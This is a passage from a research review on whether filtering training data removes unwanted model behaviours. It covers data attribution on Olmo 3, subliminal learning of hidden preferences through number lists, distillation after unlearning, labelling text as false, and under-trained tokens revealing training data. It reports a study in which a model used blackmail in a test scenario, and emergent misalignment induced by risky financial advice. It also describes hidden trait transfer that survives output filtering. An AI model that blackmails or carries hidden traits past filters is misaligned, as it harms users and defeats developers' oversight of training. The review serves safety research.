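Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse by a standard measure of text prediction and 13% worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

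The scores were a poor guide to toxicity. Many documents scored highly because of common words and punctuation, and a single score per document could miss a short toxic passage in a long harmless text. The researchers therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless answers. They selected 2% of the tokens and trained new models to give those tokens a low probability. This made the models up to ten times less toxic.

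Better scores explain only part of the improvement, because Coalson and colleagues also changed what they did with the selected text. They trained the model to avoid toxic tokens, which goes further than removing them, as do the suppression steps in *DETER*. They chose this approach because a model can still learn from toxic text that the selection misses.

### Removing fine-tuning examples from Olmo 3

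In 2026, Rosser and Lee ran a similar test on a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that the Allen Institute had used to turn the model into an assistant. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning:

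- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal political views
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. They then ranked the 25,000 examples using EK-FAC and three simpler kinds of method.

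A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Rosser and Lee had a larger Olmo model write answers that strongly showed a behaviour and answers that lacked it, then trained the probe to tell them apart. An example's score is:

s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the model's average activity while it processes example x, μ is the average of h(x) over the training examples, and w is the direction that separates the two kinds of answer.

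The activation method instead measures how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on questions that bring out the behaviour. A training example scores highly if fine-tuning changed the activity on that example in the same direction. The last method uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge to rate how strongly each example might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly. Probes were much cheaper to run than the judge. Probes and judges detect signs of a behaviour in the text, so a high score is weaker evidence of causation than the name "attribution" suggests.

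#### The positive control

The researchers needed to know that these methods could find a cause before drawing conclusions from a failed removal. To test this, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice produces emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

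| How the researchers chose examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge missed 163 risky examples, nearly 3% of the remaining data, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned answers in the test. EK-FAC removed more risky examples than the activation method did but reduced misalignment less, so the number of risky examples removed does not fully predict how much misalignment falls.

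#### Most behaviours survived

For each of the seven behaviours, Rosser and Lee removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random. They repeated the test with 25%. For most behaviours, no method did clearly better than random removal.

The model validated feelings as often after 10% of the examples were removed as it had before. Only about 0.2% of the examples used the word "valid" about feelings or concerns, and 1.2% contained the word "feeling", so the removal should have been large enough to include nearly all of them.

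Fine-tuning largely failed in the run where the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, and the model behaved in every respect as it had before fine-tuning. To test the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers also removed examples in steps. The behaviour declined at about the same rate whether the judge chose the examples or they were picked at random.

Bold type was a simpler test case because a program can find every instance. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from the training data but kept the words. The share of answers with bold type did not fall. This result comes from a single inexpensive training setup, so it needs replication.

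Refusal was the exception, because removing examples chosen by the probe or the judge made the model refuse less. The researchers also trained a model only on programming problems, which did not make it refuse more than before fine-tuning. It began to refuse when they added the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal. Together, these results are good evidence that the examples caused the refusals.

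### Concentrated and diffuse influence

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the behaviours that survived. The model may have learned them during fine-tuning, from weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, or it may have learned them earlier, and fine-tuning only made it act as an assistant more consistently.

A simple model shows why removal works badly when influence is diffuse. Suppose m training examples support a behaviour, and its strength on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

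strength = 1 − e^(−m/500)

If 1,000 of 25,000 examples support the behaviour, its strength is 0.86. If a method finds 950 of them, removing those 950 reduces the strength to about 0.10. If 20,000 examples support the behaviour, removing 6,250 of them leaves its strength at almost exactly 1. Removing any one of the 20,000 would make almost no difference, so an accurate influence function would give each a score near zero, even though together they cause the whole behaviour.

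Rosser and Lee fine-tuned some models only on programming problems and others only on reasoning and science problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared to some degree, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker. This could be because these examples carry weak signals for many behaviours, or because almost any assistant-style data brings out habits that the model already has.

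Other tests suggest that the model learned most of the behaviours before fine-tuning. Olmo 3's midtraining included 100 billion tokens with many instructions and worked answers, some from a collection that also supplied fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, the model often lost track of the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. Its behaviour was closer to that of the fine-tuned model when the researchers started its response with "Okay," or counted only usable answers. When they gave it the released assistant's answers, cut off just before a behaviour appeared, it continued most of them in the same way as the assistant.

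In this test, fine-tuning seemed to have taught the model both to validate feelings and to refuse requests, but filtering reliably weakened only refusal. Learning before fine-tuning therefore cannot explain every case in which filtering fails to weaken a behaviour.

Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version of Olmo 3 from before midtraining, to reduce the effect of that stage. This version needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as an assistant. They tested two behaviours, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, but the effect was still smaller than they had expected. Models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so part of the reduction may come from weaker training.

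### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that removing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often has little effect. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They compared the prompts' original answers with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

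When trained on the Gemini answers, the model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year. It also used blackmail in an artificial test scenario. When trained on the original answers, it did much less of both, so these behaviours came largely from Gemini's answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, the Gemini answer, the original answer or both mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to these prompts with the original ones removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts and answers had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

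Replacing an answer teaches the model what to do in that situation, whereas deleting it leaves the model to generalise from the remaining answers. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of AI behaving well to the pretraining data changed a model more than removing text about AI did.

Blackmail also had several sufficient causes. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, in which at least one model had refused a request, was enough to increase blackmail. The researchers argue that attribution based on small removals works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but poorly when many different parts of the data can each produce the behaviour.

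### What a pretraining test would require

Both sets of experiments removed text from the fine-tuning data of models that had already trained on far more text. They show that filtering fine-tuning data may not remove a behaviour, but not that the behaviour would survive if the developer also removed the responsible texts from pretraining and midtraining. A model trained from scratch has no earlier stage in which to learn the behaviour, although the influence could still be spread across much of its pretraining data.

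The evidence from pretraining is mixed. Coalson and colleagues' toxicity results resemble those from Olmo 3, but their model was small and their attribution scores were poor. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, greatly reduced their model's knowledge of dangerous biology by deleting less than a tenth of the training text. This fits their view that filtering works better on specialised knowledge than on dispositions. However, refusal is a disposition, and it was the only behaviour that filtering reliably weakened in Olmo 3.

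To compare a specialised skill fairly with a habit such as presenting both sides, researchers would score all the pretraining and midtraining text for its influence on each. They would replace the same amount of high-scoring text with other text in each case, then train several models from scratch. As a control, they would train matching models with randomly chosen text replaced instead. They would also plant a behaviour with a known source to check the scores. Every model would receive the same fine-tuning, since a behaviour may become visible only once a model acts as an assistant.

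A large developer could afford to score the text. Coalson and colleagues needed 7.5 hours on one H100 processor to score a billion tokens with their 160-million-parameter model, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 110,000 processor-hours. Training the models would cost much more. A cheaper experiment could start from Olmo 3's pretrained checkpoint and repeat only the 100 billion tokens of midtraining, with and without the selected text. That would show whether the assistant habits come from midtraining, but not the effect of also removing their sources from the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

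## Discarded text that returns through rewriting, teacher models and labels

Data attribution cannot trace the influence of a discarded page that another model rewrote or trained on. Researchers study these routes by setting them up deliberately and comparing the resulting models. In other experiments, they keep the unwanted text but label it as harmful or false, then test how much it still affects the model.

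### Rewriting rejected pages

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text that quality filters reject by having a language model rewrite it. Their method, REWIRE, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the rule-filtered RefinedWeb collection.
2. Give every page to Llama 3.3 70B, which works out the purpose of the page and writes an improved version.
3. Score the rewritten pages with a new quality classifier and keep the top 10%.
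4. Train on these pages together with the top-scoring 10% of the originals, selected as for DCLM-Baseline.

About 82% of the rewritten pages that passed came from originals that the usual filter would have rejected. The quality scores of the originals correlated only weakly with those of their rewritten versions (rank correlation 0.18). Rewritten pages supplied half of the distinct tokens in the final dataset, so roughly two fifths of the dataset consisted of rewritten versions of rejected pages.

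The table shows average scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model size | Best originals | Best originals and best rewritten pages | Best originals from a sample twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewritten pages helped at least as much as doubling the supply of web pages. For models with 3 billion parameters, most of the gain depended on using more original than rewritten text. Training on rewritten pages alone gave worse results than training on the best original pages.

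Some of the gain may have come from Llama's own knowledge instead of the rejected pages. REWIRE treats a page as a first draft, and Llama may fill gaps and add facts. To check how much of the original meaning survived, Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of 1,000 pages before and after rewriting. The two versions were generally more alike than two random pages, but less alike than a page and a copy that a model had only restyled to resemble Wikipedia. When similarity was low, the original was often very short or a list of products, and Llama had made up much of the new version. An embedding summarises a whole page, so this check could not show which facts survived.

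Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, examined this more closely. They used reinforcement learning to train small rewriting models, with one or four billion parameters, to improve a page without changing its content. The reward for each rewritten page was:

reward = 3 × (quality of new version − quality of original) + M + S + L

M is 1 if the two versions are close enough in meaning by an automatic measure, S is 1 if they have the same structure, and L is 1 if the new version is at most 25% longer. Otherwise each is 0.

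The researchers then listed the key points of 30,000 pages and checked whether the rewritten versions supported, omitted or contradicted them. The rewrites preserved about 95% of the points. RePro omitted up to 92% fewer points than methods that simply prompt a model to rewrite.

Nearly two thirds of the rewritten pages that passed the quality filter came from originals that had failed it. Yu and Xiong trained 400-million-parameter models on several combinations of text to measure what these pages contributed.

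| Text added to the best 10% of original pages | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| The next-best 10% of originals, unchanged | 18.9 |
| Rewritten versions of rejected pages only | 21.1 |
| The best rewritten versions of any pages | 21.7 |

Rewritten versions of rejected pages alone gave 77% of the full gain, while adding rejected pages unchanged gave none. A quality filter can therefore reject useful content because of its form, and rewriting recovers it. The rewriting model may still have added some knowledge of its own. But when the researchers dropped the rewards for staying close to the original, the score fell to 19.5, which suggests that preserving the pages' content and variety mattered. Testing the trained models on facts found only in rejected pages would be more direct.

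Developers who use these methods want to recover the rejected text because they rejected it only for its quality. When developers filter for safety, running the filter before rewriting keeps the pages it catches out of the rewriting model's input. A filter that runs only after rewriting may miss dangerous content if the new version avoids the words it looks for. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, flags a document only if it contains at least two listed technical terms. A rewriting model could also add dangerous details to a harmless page, so a developer would need to filter both the originals and the rewritten versions.

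### Preferences hidden in numbers

A developer can delete unwanted facts from a teacher model's outputs before training a student model, but this may not remove everything the teacher passes on.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they named subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
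2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never receives the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions.

The student often acquires the teacher's preference, although nothing in its training data mentions animals. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students were trained on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, and they named the cat between 3% and 87% of the time.

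### Why a shared starting point matters

The theoretical argument by Cloud and colleagues concerns a teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning. Such teachers also transmit preferences in practice. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by JΔ.

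The student starts as a copy of the base model and takes one training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Using squared error and a learning rate η, its weights change by:

student's change = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · (student's change) = η |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the number prompts carry no information about Δ. If the teacher acquired its preference in one small training step, moving in that direction also strengthens the preference in the student, whatever the training text is about.

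For example, suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and fine-tuning raises the teacher's by 0.3 and 0.4. If the output on a number prompt is the sum of the weights, the teacher's output is now 0.7 higher than the student's. A training step that reduces this gap raises both of the student's weights. If the second weight also affects answers about animals, those answers change too.

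The argument does not apply to a student model with a different starting point. Its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the preference, and the weights that affect the numbers it generates may have nothing to do with animals.

The proof also covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small image classifier with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digit outputs. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

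Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning to copy the extra outputs pushed its weights only very slightly towards recognising digits, but it did so on 78% of training steps. When the researchers removed this part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the extra outputs just as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematical argument to many steps and shows that a student with fewer extra outputs to copy learns less about the digits, because those outputs contain less information about how the teacher changed.

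Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift:

v = average activity with the cat instruction − average activity with a neutral instruction

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. They also added the direction for each of 16 animals to the model's activity. For four of the animals, this did not change which animal the model named as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to students.

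These directions are specific to each model. A direction taken from Qwen made Qwen's number lists easier for Qwen to predict, but OLMo's direction for the same trait made those lists harder for OLMo to predict. Training an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push it towards its own version of the preference.

### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction to each weight matrix. The correction is a product of two thin matrices:

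new weights = original weights + B × A

The rank is the number of columns in B, and a low rank allows only simple corrections. In the experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was instead strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning produced the 3% figure with 26,000 lists but transferred the preference strongly with 500,000. Repeating a smaller dataset did not have the same effect. At higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes through 26,000.

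Penalties that discourage large changes to the weights also increased transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks, penalties and varied data all make a model more likely to learn one simple change that fits every list than to memorize each list. For these lists, the simple change is to adopt the teacher's preference. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, and a developer cannot assume that limiting changes to the weights prevents it.

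However, the effect can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt, a short text that introduces the model as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same prompt but only 13% without it. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt could easily miss the transferred preference.

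Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. They removed answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student on about 11,000 of the remaining answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. Accuracy did not improve in a related experiment that used the base model's answers to the same instructions.

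The student could already count letters to some extent, so the researchers tested a completely new skill by training a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. They measured R², the share of variation in the outputs that a model's predictions explain. The teacher reached 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's filtered word lists and answers reached 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples, so the student had learned some of the more complicated pattern. But this student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned the right answer format but scored zero.

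A developer who buys text from another company's model usually gets much less information than these probabilities provide. The teacher and student also came from the same base model in every experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. Their results show that filtered outputs can transfer a skill, but not that they can transfer knowledge of a whole subject such as virology.

Transfer can also happen between different base models, though it is weaker. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model passes on a preference through ordinary answers, even after researchers have removed the recognisable references to that preference. The student is sometimes a different kind of model.

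### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

A distilled student can also lack knowledge that its teacher still has. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. Standard unlearning methods made the model very bad at Korean, but brief fine-tuning on Korean text restored the ability.

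They then trained a new model with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The new model learned English but relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never trained on Korean. Removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract gave similar results.

Another experiment shows why the starting weights matter. Lee and colleagues trained two students to copy a model that had never trained on Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from the weights of the model trained on both languages. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher. When they were fine-tuned on Korean, the student with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the teacher, while the other learned quickly. The second student's advantage must have come from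 its own earlier training, since the teacher had no training in Korean.

This is compatible with subliminal learning. A student that shares the teacher's starting weights can respond to small traces in its outputs because both models process text in the same way. A randomly initialised student processes text differently, so it mainly learns what is explicit in the outputs. In the Korean experiment, unlearning had already made the teacher poor at predicting Korean text, so there was little Korean to copy. A teacher that still wrote good Korean would teach it to a student with any starting weights.

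How well distillation works therefore depends on the quality of the unlearning step before it. After RMU, the model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% after another unlearning method, and distillation after RMU was less effective in this test.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them through distillation:

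damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the size of the noise. With a higher α, relearning was slower but repair took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing power. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

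The method was less successful on Gemma 2 2B, a finished commercial model. It slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of nearly five points. The researchers think they trained the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text for distillation as Google had for pretraining.

When a developer pretrains a model from random weights on another company's synthetic text, the main risk is therefore the text's explicit content. This probably applies to most of the synthetic text in the *K2-Horizon* corpus. Hidden transfer is a greater concern in later training, when a developer fine-tunes a model on the outputs of another model from the same base. If the other model was trained on text the developer wanted to exclude, filtering its outputs may not remove that text's influence.

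### Labelling unwanted text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep unwanted text and mark it, so that the model learns to recognise such text without producing it by default. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A program scored each passage, for example for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. After training, the researchers began prompts with the "good" marker, which reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten.

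With markers, the model learns to predict each token from the label as well as the preceding text:

P(next token | preceding text, label)

Suppose a fifth of passages are bad, and an insult follows a certain phrase in 30% of bad passages and 1% of good ones. Without labels, the model learns to produce an insult after that phrase 6.8% of the time. With perfect labels, it does so 1% of the time after the "good" marker. If the labelling program wrongly marks a tenth of the bad passages as good, the rate rises to 1.7%. Bad text that goes undetected is therefore a problem for labels as well as filters, which fits the fine-tuning results in *Don't Inoculate Everything*.

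*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues, describes a variation in which the warning appears inside the text. A program inserts a special token at random positions, about once every 20 tokens, only in passages that a safety classifier judges unsafe. When the trained model writes, another program considers several possible continuations and avoids those after which the model is likely to produce the warning token. This method uses what the model learned from unsafe text to detect when it is about to write something similar.

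Labels can also help a model retain useful facts when much of its training data is junk. In controlled experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. This reduced the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, as if naming its source, the reduction was only a factor of two. The token allowed the model to prioritise the useful text while still training on all the junk.

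### Documents marked as false

A plain-language warning may not have the same effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe invented facts after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that present those facts as true. In one test, the researchers opened the documents with a one-sentence warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false.

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models picked out the warning and identified the documents as false. Training on the documents still made the models more likely to treat the invented facts as true. Clear warnings reduced this effect only for the most implausible facts.

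A different kind of training prevented this. The researchers told the model that a set of claims was false and trained it to pretend they were true. The model did not then treat the claims as true when it answered normally, possibly because it could learn them as part of a role. With the simple warning, the model was still mostly trained to predict ordinary text that presented the false claims as true, and one sentence at the start did little to separate that text from everything else the model knew.

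Developers can also train a model to believe a claim only when the prompt contains it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many invented facts. Each document began with the relevant fact between special markers. The finished model was meant to accept any new fact placed between the same markers as if it had learned it in pretraining. On some tests, but not others, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning separately for each fact. It worked better when the training data covered more facts.

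A label therefore does not remove a text's influence, because the text still appears in training batches and changes the weights. At best, the label makes the model use what it learned from the text only in certain contexts. This seems to require consistent labels and training that shows the model how to behave differently when the label is absent, not just a statement that the document is false.

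Conditional influence may be acceptable for toxic language, but it is much less suitable for dangerous knowledge. A user might find a prompt that elicits it, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to ignore the label. Developers could measure the fine-tuning risk by training one model with the dangerous text labelled and another with it deleted, then comparing how much fine-tuning each needs to answer dangerous questions.

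## Traces of excluded text in released models

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot measure a text's influence by retraining the model without it. They can instead study the model's vocabulary and answers, whatever the developer publishes about its filters, and sometimes the model's weights.

### How a string gets a token the model never learns

Most developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which works as follows:

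1. Take a sample of text and split it into single bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most common pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 200,000 for OpenAI's later models.

A string that is common enough in the sample used to build a tokenizer becomes a single token. Developers usually prepare this sample separately from the model's training set, so a token may rarely or never occur in training if they later filter out text containing it or reuse the tokenizer with different data.

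Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained. A model represents each token it reads by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. In many models, an input embedding changes only when its token occurs in the text, apart from the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. For a token that never occurs:

length after n steps = starting length × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ

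With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a weight decay strength λ of 0.1, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Anyone with the weights can look for unusually short embeddings.

Some tokens are under-trained for reasons unrelated to filtering. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces it creates, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" as well as the username "TheNitromeFan". Once the full name has a token, the fragment rarely occurs alone.

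### SolidGoldMagikarp

Glitch tokens became widely known in 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins described strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce bizarre text in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They included "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and "petertodd", the username of a cryptocurrency developer. Before OpenAI changed it in February 2023, ChatGPT often responded to requests for a poem about "petertodd" with a poem about itself.

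In a later post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), the same researchers looked for the origins of about 140 such strings. Several were names of people who counted upwards on a Reddit forum. Others came from an online shop's software, video game logs or a Japanese mobile game. Filters often remove such repetitive text, which could explain why the strings had their own tokens but rarely appeared in the models' training data. The post does not explain why the strings caused errors.

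Land and Bartolo tested the link to training data more systematically. For each model, they selected the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked most under-trained. They then used repetitive prompts that should make the model very likely to produce a given token, and confirmed the token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Several models can be compared because they shared a tokenizer but had different training data.

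| Model | Tokenizer | Training data compared with the tokenizer's sample | Confirmed tokens, out of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Similar | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | Different | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Different | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | Same collection | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | Same collection | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | Different | 178 |

The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. An under-trained token therefore shows a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Filtering can cause this mismatch, but so can training the model on a different collection of text.

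OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the model's embeddings with the number of times each token occurred in the data. The two were strongly correlated, even for common tokens. OLMo's weights were therefore a good indicator of how much it had trained on a token, but not of why a token was rare.

### Spam phrases in OpenAI's Chinese vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 with a larger vocabulary that had more tokens for languages other than English. More than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, according to a report quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*.

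Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts classify all the tokens with more than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Of these, 459 referred to online gambling, 219 to pornography and the rest to things such as unofficial game servers. A classifier trained on these labels found much lower shares in other companies' vocabularies, including 1.0% in Qwen's and 0.17% in DeepSeek's. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens.

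The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to repeat or explain normal and polluted phrases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Vocabulary | Repeats normal phrases | Repeats polluted phrases | Explains normal phrases | Explains polluted phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | Newer | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
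| GPT-4.1 | Newer | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | Newer | 92.6 | 36.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo could repeat the polluted phrases because its tokenizer splits them into shorter, familiar tokens. The newer models receive each phrase as a single token, so their input does not include its individual characters.

One explanation is that OpenAI removed the spam after building the tokenizer, so the models hardly trained on these tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the spam stayed in the pretraining data but was missing from later training stages. To show how spam could get past filters, they describe a page in mC4, a public web collection, that is mostly ordinary news but has a gambling phrase appearing 67 times at its beginning and end.

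The weights of gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in 2025, provide some evidence for the second explanation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the models' tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. In the post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, nearly all of them reserved tokens or stray bytes. None was a spam phrase, and some spam phrases had unusually long embeddings. If OpenAI had removed every page containing these phrases, their embeddings should have shrunk too. But readers of the post objected that other factors affect an embedding's length, and that the argument depends on training settings OpenAI has not published.

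Finke also asked several models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. GPT-5 and gpt-oss recognised an explicit phrase about watching pornography and several other tokens. A model has no access to a token's characters and cannot infer its meaning from them, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. The phrase could have come from an article about spam, however, so its translation does not show that the training data included a pornographic website.

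It also does not show that a filter failed. OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, but the model card does not mention spam.

#### Estimating how much spam there was

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of spam from the tokens' numbers. Byte-pair encoding generally creates common tokens first, so a token's number i indicates roughly how frequent it was in the sample:

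frequency of token i ≈ c × i⁻ᵏ

The researchers fitted the constants c and k to public collections. As a test, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. The actual share was 2.14%.

They then applied the method to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated its frequency at 0.000085%. They compared this with the share of text the name takes up on pages that mention it, and concluded that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they added such pages to the Pile at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

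This shows that the estimate is plausible for the tokenizer's sample. Applying it to GPT-4o's training data assumes that OpenAI used similar text for both, which would be false if OpenAI filtered the training data more strictly.

#### Signs of over-represented text

A model's output weights can also show which text was especially common in training. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a table of numbers, to these weights and listed the tokens most strongly associated with each direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent group of tokens was English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, which suggests that Google's training data included many digitised old books.

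In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions favoured words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These directions appeared in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so later training had not removed them. However, without knowing what Alibaba tried to filter out, an outsider cannot tell whether the words came from text that a filter missed.

### Glitch tokens in current models

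*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens still occur in recent models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. To measure how common these tokens are, the researchers tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

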